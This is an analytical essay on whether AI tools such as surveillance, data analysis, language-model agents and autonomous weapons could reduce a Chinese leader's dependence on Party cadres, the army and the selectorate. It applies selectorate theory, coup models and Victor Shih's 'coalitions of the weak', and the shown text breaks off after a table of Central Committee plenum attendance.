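# Whether AI reduces a Chinese leader's dependence on Party cadres and the selectorate

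## The offices and people through which a Chinese leader governs

China is a one-party state led by the general secretary of the Communist Party of China, currently Xi Jinping. He governs through officials who run provinces and counties, investigators who watch those officials, police, and an army that belongs to the Party. Some of these people could, in principle, also remove him. Artificial intelligence might let a leader do without many of them, or he might only replace them with other people. Judging this requires knowing who they are and what he needs them for.

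China has parallel hierarchies of Party committees and government offices, running from Beijing down to the small towns. At every level the Party's leader outranks the government's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. For example, a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor, and a city's Party secretary outranks the mayor. The Party sets the direction and leaves administration to the government. Premier Li Qiang heads the government's cabinet, the State Council. Xi's power comes from two Party posts he has held since 2012, general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He is also president, a head-of-state post with limited responsibilities.

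### The Party on paper

On paper, the leaders' authority comes from the Party's members. Under the *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (Qiushi's English text, 2023), a National Congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee. The Central Committee meets in full session, called a plenum, at least once a year. It elects the Political Bureau (Politburo), the Politburo's Standing Committee and the general secretary, who must already sit on the Standing Committee. It also decides who belongs to the Central Military Commission. Between plenums, the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers.

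| Body | Size in late 2026 | Who chooses it, on paper |
|---|---|---|
| National Congress | 2,360 delegates, for the 2027 meeting | 38 electoral units across the country |
| Central Committee | about 191 full members, plus alternates | National Congress |
| Politburo | 22 | Central Committee |
| Politburo Standing Committee | 7 | Central Committee |
| General secretary | 1 | Central Committee |
| Central Military Commission | 7 seats, 2 of them filled | Central Committee |

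Some of these numbers are lower than those in most reference works because Xi has been purging senior figures. The Central Committee had 205 full members in April 2026. Caixin's summary of personnel changes at the October plenum, *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026), counted 24 full members expelled and ten alternates promoted, which leaves about 191. The Politburo began with 24 members in 2022 and has lost three since 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026). It gained one in October, General Zhang Shengmin, who is also the only member of the military commission besides Xi, according to Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to strengthen* (2026).

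The Party's 21st congress will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027. The election of its delegates allows some competition, but the Party controls who can stand. Each of the 38 electoral units must put up over 15 percent more candidates than it has seats, according to Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026). Before the vote, the units assess the nominees, chiefly on political stance, and cut the list twice. A review committee then vets the winners. Xi himself presided over the meetings that adopted the election rules, according to Xinhua's *What to know about election of delegates to 21st CPC National Congress* (2026), so the leader supervises the choice of the delegates who elect the Central Committee, which in turn elects the leader.

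CSIS (2025), a Washington research institute, calls the selection of the Politburo opaque. The official record at People's Daily Online's *中国共产党中央委员会全体会议* shows that the present Central Committee held its first plenum on 23 October 2022, the day after the congress elected it. That same day it elected the Politburo, the Standing Committee and the general secretary, and settled the membership of the military commission. This speed suggests that a smaller group had made the choices earlier. The Central Committee's formal power still has some importance, because the general secretary holds office by its vote and a group that wanted to replace him would have an obvious place to make the change official. However, the Party constitution's chapter on central organisations has no procedure for dismissing a general secretary and no limit on the number of terms.

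### How officials get their posts

A cadre is an official whom the Party appoints or approves for a post. This system is known by its Soviet name, the *nomenklatura*. Party committees keep lists of leading positions to which they can appoint people and from which they can dismiss them, along with lists of reserve candidates. The positions include many outside the Party itself, in government offices, state firms and cultural institutions. At the centre, the Party's Organization Department recruits, trains and assigns cadres.

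The Party has too many officials for Beijing to pick them all, so each level picks the leaders of the level below it. The centre chooses provincial leaders. Kostka and Yu (2015), who studied 898 municipal Party secretaries, pointed out that city leaders are the first group down the hierarchy whom provincial organization departments choose instead. Cities then choose county leaders, so the centre picks neither the county leaders nor the people who appoint them. At the end of 2024 there were 31 provincial Party committees, 397 at city level and 2,772 at county level, according to official statistics relayed in Chinascope's *CCP Membership Surpasses 100 Million, Grassroots Party Organizations Reach Full Coverage Nationwide*.

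Local Party congresses formally elect their own committees, but Article 13 of the Party constitution, in Qiushi's text, lets the next level up transfer or designate local leaders whenever the local congress is not in session. That is nearly all the time, because a local congress meets once every five years.

Formal procedure has not driven out personal ties. Under Mao Zedong, higher leaders decided who got which job, and Guo (2024), in *Patterns of Appointment and Promotion in China’s Officialdom*, describes the later reforms as attempts to correct excessive centralisation, nepotism, private networks and tenure for life. Officials gain followers of their own through these networks. According to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, future national leaders usually rise through provincial and municipal posts, where they build connections and patronage ties, and those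 places and people remain their power base after they move to Beijing.

The provincial Party secretary is the most important official outside the capital. The secretary, who is nearly always a man, leads the province's Party committee, outranks its governor, and oversees the choice of its city leaders. A province may have more people than a large European country, and the provinces handle much of day-to-day government. As Burns explained in his 1987 account of the nomenklatura, a governor holds the same rank as a minister in Beijing, so a ministry does not outrank the provincial government that has to carry out its plans. Some provincial secretaries, including Shanghai's, also sit on the Politburo and take part in national decisions.

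### The investigators, the police and the army

Several organisations exist largely to keep everyone else in line, and they answer to the top by different routes.

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates Party members for breaches of "discipline", which covers both corruption and political disloyalty. Its head sits on the Standing Committee. His top deputy runs the National Commission of Supervision, formally a government agency, which investigates public employees whether or not they belong to the Party. Another deputy, General Zhang, oversees discipline inside the armed forces and also helps command them as Xi's one remaining colleague on the military commission.

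The Ministry of Public Security runs the ordinary police. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service and works against foreign spies and people the Party regards as subversive. A Party body, the Commission for Political and Legal Affairs, oversees both government ministries, the courts and the prosecutors. According to the Congressional Research Service, a former minister of state security leads the commission and the current minister of public security is his deputy.

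The Central Military Commission commands the People's Liberation Army, the militia, and the People's Armed Police, all of which formally serve the Party rather than the country. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force and the largest armed force trained for domestic unrest, and the police ministry does not control it. The Party constitution gives the commission's chairman, Xi, overall responsibility for its work. This gives him a personal command that, on paper, he does not have over the Politburo.

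The Party had nearly 101.29 million members at the end of 2025, about 7 percent of the population, according to the Organization Department's figure in eHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026). Xinhua puts the number of Party organisations at over 5.4 million. Most members hold no office, and over half of those who joined in 2025 worked in frontline production and similar jobs. Many teachers, nurses and clerks on the public payroll never join, so Party membership is not a count of the people who run the state. The leader governs directly through a much smaller group, made up of the secretaries and committee members at the three levels below the centre and the heads of the agencies.

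### Why orders go astray

Getting those people to do what the leader wants is harder than appointing them. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the leader) gives a task to an agent (an official) who wants things the principal does not, such as promotion or a quiet life, and knows things the principal cannot see, such as how hard he worked and what happened. The problem is hard to manage only when both conditions hold, because an official who shared the leader's aims could work unwatched, and one whose every act was visible could get away with little.

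Suppose Beijing promotes county secretaries whose counties grow. A secretary in a poor county has a bad year. He can report it and lose his chance of promotion, or he can add 3 percent to the output figure. The city above him has its own target and little reason to look closely, so it adds 3 percent to the total it passes on, and the province does the same. These small exaggerations leave Beijing with a figure about 9 percent too high. If Beijing plans taxes or grain purchases using that figure, the county has to meet demands based on output it never produced.

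The example is invented, but Xi made the same complaint in January 2026, when he warned against "two-faced" officials who loudly support the centre's directives and then do as they please. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) quotes Anthony Saich, a China scholar at Harvard, who thinks Xi controls the political centre but remains frustrated with local officials who "feign compliance or remain passive".

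The obvious remedies are to reward results, inspect and punish. The Party does all three, but each has a problem. When results arrive as reports, officials are rewarded for what they report. Inspectors are also agents, with their own careers and friends, so someone must watch them. Punishment can make the information worse. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, who holds a chair in modern Chinese studies at Zurich, told Loo that cadres now face penalties both for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they put their effort into visible work: documenting everything, chasing rankings, and "reporting the numbers the superiors want". A campaign against empty formality then produces more of it. If he is right, a leader can be strong enough to dismiss any official and still not know what is going on in a county.

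### Needing people for work and needing them for survival

The principal-agent problem concerns people who do the leader's work badly. Discussions of AI and autocracy often confuse it with a separate problem, the threat from people who might remove him.

A leader depends on people for work when his orders can't be carried out without them or a substitute. He depends on people for survival when they could remove him by voting him out, arresting him, or standing aside while others do it. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if those people refused. If the clerks in a county tax office stopped work, revenue would fall but the leader would stay in office. If most of the Central Committee and the commanders nearest Beijing turned against him together, he could be removed within days, even if every tax office stayed open.

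Many people both carry out the work of government and have some influence over whether the leader stays in power. A provincial secretary on the Politburo runs a territory and has a say in national decisions. A general trains soldiers and could perhaps lead them against the government. But millions of people do the work, while perhaps a few hundred, or far fewer, could realistically take part in removing a general secretary. Political scientists call everyone with some say in choosing the leader the selectorate. Its size in China is disputed.

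Replacing one person is also easier than replacing a whole group. The Party can find a new secretary for any one county within a week, but it could not replace all 2,772 county secretaries that quickly. Similarly, Xi has removed senior figures a few at a time, which shows that he does not depend on any one of them but is much weaker evidence of how he would fare if most of them acted together.

So a government could use software to halve its clerical staff and leave the leader as exposed to a coup as before, because the clerks were not a threat to him. A system that gave early warning of plots would protect his position even if it did none of the clerks' work.

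The two kinds of dependence are connected, however, because people who do important work acquire the information, subordinates and habit of being obeyed that a plotter needs. A general is dangerous because soldiers are used to following his orders. If a machine took over his work, he might lose the means to threaten the leader, or those means might pass to whoever controls the machine. Much of the disagreement about AI and Chinese politics is about which of these outcomes to expect.

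A Chinese leader depends on cadres and soldiers to get work done, and on the selectorate to stay in power. The question is whether AI can reduce either kind of dependence, and whether reducing the first would also reduce the second. He might also end up needing fewer cadres but more engineers.

"AI" here covers several technologies with different uses. Surveillance systems recognise faces on camera footage, follow phones and scan messages, and a government can use them to monitor the public or its own officials. Data analysis searches records for patterns that a human inspector would miss. In the invented county, a program might compare reported output with electricity use and freight traffic, and flag any mismatch. That would directly address the principal-agent problem, provided that the county does not also supply the electricity figures.

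Language models, the technology behind chatbots, read and write text. When connected to other software, they become agents (not in the economists' sense), which carry out tasks with many steps, such as checking an application against the rules, asking for a missing document and drafting the decision. They are mostly relevant to a leader's dependence on cadres for work, because so much of what a cadre's office does is paperwork. They could also read more of the reports from lower levels than any leader's staff could.

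Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. They matter to a leader who fears his own army more than a foreign one, because officers and soldiers must now carry out an order to fire on a crowd or a mutinous unit, and any of them may refuse. With autonomous weapons, he would rely instead on the machines and the people who maintain them.

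## Selectorate theory and how AI would enter it

AI could reduce the number of people a leader needs, but a few supporters can cost more to keep loyal than many. Selectorate theory is a political science model of what loyalty costs. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) asked why leaders who bring peace and prosperity so often lose office while leaders who preside over corruption and war keep it. They assumed that every leader's first aim is to stay in power. What he must do to stay there depends on how many supporters he needs and how many other people could replace them.

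### The challenger's offer

The selectorate (S) is the group of people who have a say in choosing the leader and a chance of sharing the rewards of power. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in office. In a democracy, S is all the voters and W is roughly half of them. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, a review of the field by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), describes W as tiny relative to S in a personal dictatorship. W measures only the leader's dependence on others for political survival, so replacing every tax clerk in China with software would leave it unchanged.

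The leader spends his revenue on public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads, schools and a free press, and on private goods that go only to the coalition, such as cash, contracts and permission to take bribes. A leader with 50 essential supporters can give each of them a villa, but with 50 million he does better to build hospitals, because the total cost of private rewards rises with the size of the coalition. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, use that remainder to measure his security, since the more he has left, the better his chances of surviving.

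A challenger then needs a coalition of the same size, with at least one member drawn from the leader's. In the model, a single defection is enough to bring the leader down. The challenger can promise to hand out the whole treasury, since he has nothing to lose, but nobody should believe he will keep doing so for long. Every leader likes some people more than others, perhaps because they went to the same school or come from the same province, and nobody knows a new leader's preferences until he is in office. He then rebuilds his coalition around the people he likes best. Someone who helped him into power has a W/S chance of a permanent place, the same as anyone else in the selectorate.

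If a member of the present coalition defects, he gives up his place for one very good year and then only a chance of a place in the new leader's coalition. When W is small compared with S, he would probably be left out, so he stays even if the present leader pays him little. Selectorate theorists call this the loyalty norm.

### What loyalty costs

A simplified version of the model shows how the price changes. It leaves out public goods and assumes that twice as much money is worth twice as much to the person who gets it. R is the government's yearly revenue, and v is what each coalition member receives per year. The discount factor, d, is the value of a payment next year as a fraction of the value of the same payment now. At d = 0.9, a promise of 100 yuan next year is worth 90 yuan today.

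Staying loyal brings v every year, which is worth v/(1 − d) in today's money. Defecting brings an equal share of the treasury, R/W, in the first year, and after that a W/S chance of receiving v every year. That is worth R/W + [d/(1 − d)] × (W/S) × v. A member stays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which works out as:

v ≥ (1 − d)R / [W(1 − dW/S)]

Multiplying by W gives the leader's total bill, (1 − d)R / (1 − dW/S).

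Suppose revenue is 1 billion yuan a year, d is 0.9, and the leader needs 200 supporters out of a selectorate of 2,000. The leader must pay each supporter about 549,000 yuan a year. A challenger could offer a supporter 5 million yuan for the first year, but after that the supporter would have only a one-in-ten chance of receiving 549,000 a year. Both options have a present value of about 5.49 million yuan, so the supporter has no reason to switch sides. The leader pays out 11.0 percent of revenue and keeps the rest.

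Now suppose AI takes over so much of the work of protecting him that he needs only 20 supporters.

| Supporters needed (W) | People who could fill those places (S) | Yearly pay per supporter | Total bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.55 million yuan | 11.0% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 5.05 million yuan | 10.1% |
| 20 | 200 | 5.49 million yuan | 11.0% |
| 20 | 40 | 9.09 million yuan | 18.2% |
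| 20 | 20 | 50 million yuan | 100% |

If the selectorate stays at 2,000, cutting the coalition by nine-tenths saves the leader less than one percent of revenue, and the leader must pay each remaining supporter about nine times as much. Total spending on the coalition hardly falls because the challenger now has fewer people to buy and can offer each of them ten times as much. With d at 0.9, that spending cannot fall below 10 percent of revenue, however small the coalition gets.

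But the bill can rise a long way if the 20 places require a rare skill, such as keeping the army's command software running. If only 40 people have that skill, a defector has an even chance of a place under the next leader. He has much less to fear from a change of leader, so he can ask for more. The leader's bill rises to 18.2 percent, even though he has 180 fewer supporters. If nobody else could do the job, the 20 would take everything. To be no worse off than at the start, the leader would need at least 200 people who could fill the 20 places.

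Some places may not require the rare skill. Suppose that only ten of the 20 places required it, that 20 people had it, and that the leader could pay specialists and non-specialists different amounts (in the original model, he must pay everyone the same). The bill would be about 14.1 percent, and nearly two-thirds of it would go to the ten specialists.

How much a leader saves with a smaller coalition depends on what defectors can count on receiving. In the calculation above, they are certain to collect the first year's pay. Gehlbach and colleagues present a one-period version in which the challenger may drop them before they collect anything, and the leader's total payment to supporters is R × W/S. Going from 200 supporters to 20 then cuts that payment from 10 percent of revenue to 1 percent, but if there are only 40 candidates for the 20 places, it rises to 50 percent. The saving from needing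 fewer people therefore depends on how the model is set up, while in both versions the leader pays more when supporters are hard to replace.

A claim about how AI affects a leader's supporters therefore has to cover both how many people could still bring him down (W) and how many could replace them (S). An argument that AI makes a leader safer by lowering W is incomplete unless it also covers AI's effect on S.

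### Getting from 200 supporters to 20

The table compares a leader's position before and after the coalition shrinks, but omits the transition, when 180 powerful people lose their places. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examined this problem in their 2008 article. Members of a small coalition would gain from making it smaller still if they kept their own places, because fewer people would share the private goods. But they don't know who will be kept, and they have good reason to doubt the leader's assurances, since he has an incentive to reassure all of them.

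In the example, a place in the coalition of 200 is worth 5.49 million yuan in today's money. A place among the final 20 is worth about 50.5 million, but a member with a one-in-ten chance of getting it can expect only 5.05 million. That 8 percent loss, before counting the risk of prison or worse, is enough to make a member defect if the leader had been paying him just enough to stay.

So the leader has to present the cut as already done. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979 and six days later called the country's leading figures to a meeting at the ruling party's headquarters. He announced that he had discovered a plot, almost certainly invented, and read out 68 names one at a time. Guards led the accused away, and those he had not named cheered. The regime later executed 22 of the accused.

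AI would make this harder to repeat in one respect. Saddam needed an afternoon and some armed guards, but automating a police force or an army would take years, and the people it made dispensable would see it coming. Under the model, they should move against the leader before the system works. They might not, because each would be taking a great personal risk for the benefit of all. The model leaves out this difficulty by assuming that one defector is enough to remove the leader and that the defector won't be arrested.

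### Revolt and differing interests

The 2003 model also has no revolutions. People outside the selectorate can work less if taxes are too high, but they cannot overthrow the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added a revolutionary who appeals to the whole population. In the expanded model, some public goods make a revolt more likely to succeed. Freedom of assembly, a free press and open government help people find out what the government is doing and organise against it.

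This puts leaders with middling coalitions in the most danger. People are unhappy but cannot organise when the coalition is very small, and could organise but are fairly content when it is very large. In the article's numerical illustration, the danger lies between coalitions of 39 and 662. A leader in that range can give people more, so that they have less reason to revolt, or take away the public goods that help them revolt. He prefers to take away public goods when the coalition is below 494, and his preference is stronger if he has income from oil or foreign aid, which doesn't depend on a productive population. Without such income he loses more by doing this, because in the model the same public goods also make people productive.

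Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, object to that last step. The model treats schools, railways and press freedom as a single quantity that rises or falls together, so it does not allow for a ruler who builds railways and jails journalists. China and Vietnam have done both for decades. The objection is strong and bears directly on AI, because automated censorship and surveillance are meant to stop people from organising without cutting schools or railways. If they work, a leader could get the political benefit of withdrawing public goods without the economic cost. He would be safer from popular unrest but would still have to pay his coalition as much as before.

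Gallagher and Hanson also object that the model assumes everyone in the selectorate wants the same things, so any two coalitions of 20 behave identically. They argue that in practice a narrow coalition may produce rapid growth or simple theft, depending on what its members want, and that a theory that ignores this "assumes away politics itself". They have a point here too. If a leader replaced 20 generals with 20 engineers, W and S could both stay the same and the model would predict no change, even though the two groups have different ambitions and generals have more often seized power. A 2025 paper by Knutsen and colleagues argues that the diversity of a regime's supporters, as well as their number, affects how long it lasts, according to a summary by V-Dem, a research project that collects expert ratings of political systems.

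### Watching the coalition

The original model assumes that members of the leader's coalition keep their places permanently, though the fate of Stalin's and Mao's colleagues suggests otherwise. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) shows that the leader loses his advantage if members are as unsure of their future under him as they would be under a challenger. Because both then offer the same chance of staying in the coalition, the leader has to match the challenger's first-year offer in full. In the simplified example above, his spending would rise from 11 percent of revenue to all of it.

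Zeilberger treats this as an extreme case, since a leader's colleagues always know something about him, but the direction of the effect still matters. Purges frighten supporters, who then need more money to stay. Those who survive may even benefit, which Zeilberger offers as one reason inner circles tolerate purges. An AI system that could find grounds to arrest anyone on any day would make every place in the coalition less secure, so the leader might have to pay supporters more to stay loyal.

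A newer version of selectorate theory suggests the opposite. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles* (2026), assume that a leader learns only slowly whom he trusts, because his supporters flatter him, he reassures them, and both sides hide what they think. Each year he has some chance of identifying each unwanted supporter, whom he then replaces. Supporters who have lasted many years can therefore be fairly confident of lasting longer, so they become more loyal and he can reward them less.

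AI would presumably raise the leader's chance of identifying supporters he wouldn't trust if he knew them well. The article doesn't discuss this, but its formula illustrates the effect. Suppose the leader would trust half of his initial supporters if he knew them well, and each year he identifies 20 percent of the others. A supporter then has a 10 percent chance of losing his place in the first year. If he lasts, the risk falls to about 5 percent in the sixth year. If AI lets the leader identify 60 percent a year instead, the risk starts at 30 percent but falls below 4 percent by the fourth year and below 1 percent by the sixth. Better surveillance would therefore make the early years more dangerous for the leader's supporters, but the later years much safer for those who remain.

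That result assumes the leader never mistakes a loyal supporter for a disloyal one. Suppose the system wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal supporters each year and the leader removes them. A loyal supporter would have a 40 percent chance of losing his place within ten years, and serving the leader better would not reduce that risk. The members' position would move back towards the one Zeilberger describes. Whether surveillance reduces or increases the rewards a leader must give to keep supporters loyal therefore depends on how often it is wrong, and on whether he stops purging once he has the people he wants.

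Melnick and colleagues tested their version of the theory on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. The longer leaders had been in office, the fewer benefits and freedoms they provided, and the more they favoured private rewards over public ones. The effect was small compared with the differences between political systems. The researchers also measured years in office, which is at best a rough proxy for how much a leader knows about his colleagues.

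### The dispute over the evidence

Many of the statistical tests that the 2003 book used to support the theory did not hold up. In most countries, nobody can count the winning coalition directly, so the book estimated W and S from general features of each political system. W could take only five values and S only three. The estimates of W had a correlation of 0.8 with how democratic a country was, which made it hard to tell whether big coalitions or democracy in general explained why some governments served their people better.

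The book's solution was residualization, which replaced each country's democracy score in the statistical models with the part of the score that W and S could not predict. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that this attributes to W all the effects it shares with democracy, exactly as if the models had left democracy out. When Clarke and Stone put the actual scores back in and checked 70 results, 28 were no longer statistically significant and five were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For example, the book had estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone found to be more than four times too high.

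According to Gallagher and Hanson, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted that they had set up the tests wrongly, but ran new ones that they said still supported the theory. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical because the new tests could not fix the poor measurements. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) later built a better measure from V-Dem's ratings and compared it with eight common indicators of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. Melnick and colleagues used this measure, which scores each country from 0 to 1.

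Clarke and Stone's most damaging finding for the question of AI is that W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the original data, so the tests could not separate their effects. The worked example depends on the difference between them, because 20 supporters cost less to keep loyal when they have 2,000 possible replacements than when they have 40. The 70 results also concern matters such as savings, schooling and government spending, not what a dictator pays to keep a general loyal. The argument that supporters gain leverage when they are scarce therefore rests on the logic of the model. That logic is fairly convincing by itself, since people who are hard to replace can demand more in most areas of life.

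### Force and the threat of rebellion

In selectorate theory, leaders and challengers compete by making offers to potential supporters, and a leader who is outbid leaves office peacefully. Dictators usually lose power in other ways. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Svolik's count of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of these changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

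The same review describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which power replaces money. Four people have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and any group that is stronger than the rest can eliminate them and divide the spoils. The three weaker people have 12 between them, so they can eliminate the person with 10. They are then safe from one another, because if two of them eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would eliminate the weaker, so the weaker one refuses to take part.

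If AI raises the strongest person's power from 10 to 13, he becomes stronger than the other three combined and eliminates them all. This fairly small gain makes the person who would have been eliminated first the sole ruler. The bidding model has no change this abrupt. The result depends on the extra power belonging to him and not to whoever runs the AI. Rulers have long had the same problem with guards, since guards strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him.

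Svolik (2009), in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, built a theory of dictatorship around the threat of a coup by the dictator's allies. The dictator shares power with them but is always tempted to take more at their expense, and no court can stop him. The possibility of a coup restrains him, but his allies cannot see everything he does, so he may get away with a series of small power grabs. Svolik calls the regime a contested dictatorship while the allies can still threaten him, and an established one once he has so much power that the threat is no longer believable.

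Selectorate theory treats the leader's allies mainly as people he has to reward. Svolik argues that they also restrain him, and that he needs them to believe he will keep his promises. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help with this because regular meetings let allies monitor the dictator. But the meetings work only if the allies could rebel over what they find out.

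A model by Roger Myerson, which Gehlbach and colleagues summarize, shows why a somewhat stronger leader can be worse off. A leader faces two successive crises and asks two notables for help. Helping costs each notable 1 unit per crisis. If the leader survives both crises, each notable gains 1.2 and the leader gains 3. Helping twice would cost each notable more than the 1.2 gain, so the leader promises each a wage of 0.8 after the first crisis. If both notables help, he is sure to survive. If only one helps, he survives with a probability that measures his strength.

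Say that probability is 60 percent. If the leader pays both notables, he ends up with 1.4. If he cheats one, that one deserts and he can expect only 1.0, so he keeps his word and they know he will. At 80 percent, he can expect 1.6 from cheating one, which is more than he gets by paying both. The notables can work this out, so they have no reason to help him even in the first crisis, although he still needs them. A council where each notable can see what the other received would solve this, because both would desert if he cheated either. Above about 83 percent, each notable does better by helping in the second crisis than by standing aside, however the leader has treated either of them, so he could keep the wages and still get their help. Gehlbach and colleagues note that further commitment problems may follow, and with these numbers they do. Notables who expect no wage won't help in the first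 crisis, because helping costs 1 and reaching the second would gain them only 0.2, and the leader falls without their help.

An AI system that did part of the notables' job would move a leader along this scale. If it moved him from 60 percent to 80, his allies would no longer trust him unless he let them monitor him. Even at 90 percent he would still need them, because in the model no leader survives a crisis without the help of at least one notable. Early systems are likely to succeed only partly, which might be the most dangerous result for him.

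Surveillance has a separate effect, because the threat of rebellion depends on allies being able to talk to each other. If 200 powerful people cannot discuss the leader without his finding out, they are much less dangerous to him, even though W has not changed. In Svolik's terms, a contested dictatorship could become an established one without the leader replacing a single ally. He would also have less reason to share power with them, since he did so out of fear of a coup. The allies' ability to see what he is doing matters just as much. If he gave his orders directly to software and stopped bringing decisions to a council, they would find it harder to notice that he was taking power from them in time to object.

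## Whose support a Chinese leader needs, and what the purges show

Applying these models to China requires deciding who the leader's allies are, and specialists have disagreed about that for more than thirty years. The Central Committee formally elects the general secretary, but most of its members owe their jobs to the leaders they elect.

### The Central Committee, the elders and the army

Susan Shirk argued in *The Political Logic of Economic Reform* (1993) that China's top leaders and the Central Committee depend on each other, a relationship she called "reciprocal accountability". In Gallagher and Hanson's summary, top leaders choose who joins the Central Committee, and its members then have some oversight of the Politburo and some influence over it. A leader who wants to keep his post therefore has to look after people he promoted.

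Shirk used this to explain China's economic reforms. Reformist leaders made contracts with the provinces over tax revenue and with state firms over profits. Provincial officials benefited from both, so they backed the reformers against hardliners and the central bureaucracy. Each reform created supporters for the next.

Yang, one of Shirk's critics, replied that she had neglected the Party elders and the army. The removal of two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, supports this criticism. Both times Deng Xiaoping and other elderly revolutionaries made the decision, and the formal bodies approved it. By 1989 Deng was no longer on the Central Committee, but he chaired the Central Military Commission. Xi now chairs it himself, and an essay in the Journal of Democracy describes the factions of his predecessors' time as broken or gone. That leaves the army as the more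 important of the two groups Shirk neglected.

Gallagher and Hanson instead conclude from the dispute that the selectorate's membership matters more than its size. Its size hardly changed during the reform period, apart from the Standing Committee's growth from seven members to nine in 2002, but policy changed enormously. Deng brought in officials who stood to gain from markets and foreign trade, and the Party began to judge local cadres on growth and foreign investment. Vietnam's reformers divided provinces in a way that gave their side a larger share of the Central Committee. In the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev could not build such alliances with lower-level officials, so he tried political liberalisation instead and lost control of it.

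Their cases also suggest that selectorate theory is imprecise when applied to one-party states. In the 2003 data, China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical scores for W and S over nearly the whole period, although China and Vietnam eventually grew fast and North Korea stayed poor. If the formal rules have little to do with who really chooses the leader, counting the people with a vote will not identify the winning coalition. Any claim that AI will shrink China's winning coalition is therefore made without knowing the coalition's current size.

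### Allies too weak to rebel

A leader can also make his allies less dangerous without new technology. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, described one way in his book *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), which he discussed with Marquis in the interview *Victor Shih on ‘coalitions of the weak’ and how China is ruled*.

Shih agrees that no dictator can rule alone. But where the Party and army already have a working chain of command, the people at the top do not need to be good at politics. A minister with no experience can order a division to move, and it will, because the lower ranks obey whoever holds the office. He cannot replace the dictator, though, because he has no followers of his own.

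Mao's colleagues in the 1950s were strong in Shih's sense. They had long experience and large followings from their years of guerrilla war. Liu Shaoqi and Deng had been loyal to Mao for decades but also thought of themselves as his equals. After the Great Leap Forward, in which Shih says 30 to 50 million people starved, Mao's colleagues criticised him directly.

Mao gradually replaced such people with others who could not do this. Some were veterans of the Fourth Front Army, which had defied the leadership and marched south during the Long March of the 1930s, when the Party was close to extinction. This defiance stayed on their records for the rest of their careers. Others were "scribblers", junior propaganda writers. Later in the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), Mao even promoted ordinary workers and farmers to very senior posts. Shih thinks Mao arrived at this method by trial and error.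 For example, Mao relied for a time on Tao Zhu, a veteran who turned out to be protecting and promoting his own followers, and then purged him too.

To check that these officials were weak, Shih measured their connections to other officials. Selectorate theory leaves out such connections, because it covers the number of supporters but not how many other people each could bring along. The scribblers also fit the theory well. Shih says their supply was limitless, so Mao could sacrifice any of them, and in the model, supporters who are that easy to replace stay loyal for small rewards.

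Mao still needed one strong ally with military competence, and that was Lin Biao, the defence minister and his chosen successor. Shih says Mao kept Lin because of the Soviet threat in the north. After a quarrel at a Party conference in 1970, Mao wanted Lin to show his loyalty by purging the head of the air force, one of Lin's closest followers. Doing so would probably have satisfied Mao, but it would have weakened Lin's power base. Lin protected his follower, he and Mao grew more suspicious of each other, and Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing. Shih notes that the historian Frederick Teiwes considers Lin entirely innocent of plotting, but in either account Mao came to fear him.

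Weak allies can't protect themselves once the leader is gone. In October 1976, less than a month after Mao's death, his successor Hua Guofeng and several veterans had the Gang of Four arrested. Two of the four had risen as propaganda writers. Wang Dongxing, who organised the arrests, ran the Party's General Office and commanded the leaders' bodyguard.

Mao had thus already gained much of the security that people now expect AI to give a ruler. He still needed soldiers and cadres to do the work, because the method Shih describes relies on the lower ranks carrying on as before. The method also leaves less competent people at the top, which a leader can tolerate only while nothing too difficult is happening. AI might reduce this problem if good software let a minister with no followers run a ministry well, and a ruler in Mao's position might then not have needed someone like Lin Biao.

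Shih did not think Xi had reached this stage when he chose his leadership team in 2022. Premier Li Qiang and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had wide connections of their own and a long record of loyalty to Xi. Two members of the Standing Committee, Wang Huning and Ding Xuexiang, looked weaker because Wang had come from a think tank and Ding had worked only in Shanghai and Beijing. Shih expected a coalition of the weak, if one formed at all, to begin appearing at the 2027 congress or the one after.

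### Who has gone since 2022

Attendance at the Fifth Plenum in October 2026 was the lowest since 1968 among plenums with published figures, according to Hu's *The Fifth Plenum* (2026).

| | Full members | Alternates |
|---|---|---|
| Elected, October 2022 | 205 | 171 |
| Attended the Fourth Plenum, October 2025 | 168 | 147 |
| Attended the Fifth Plenum, October 2026 | 162 | 117 |

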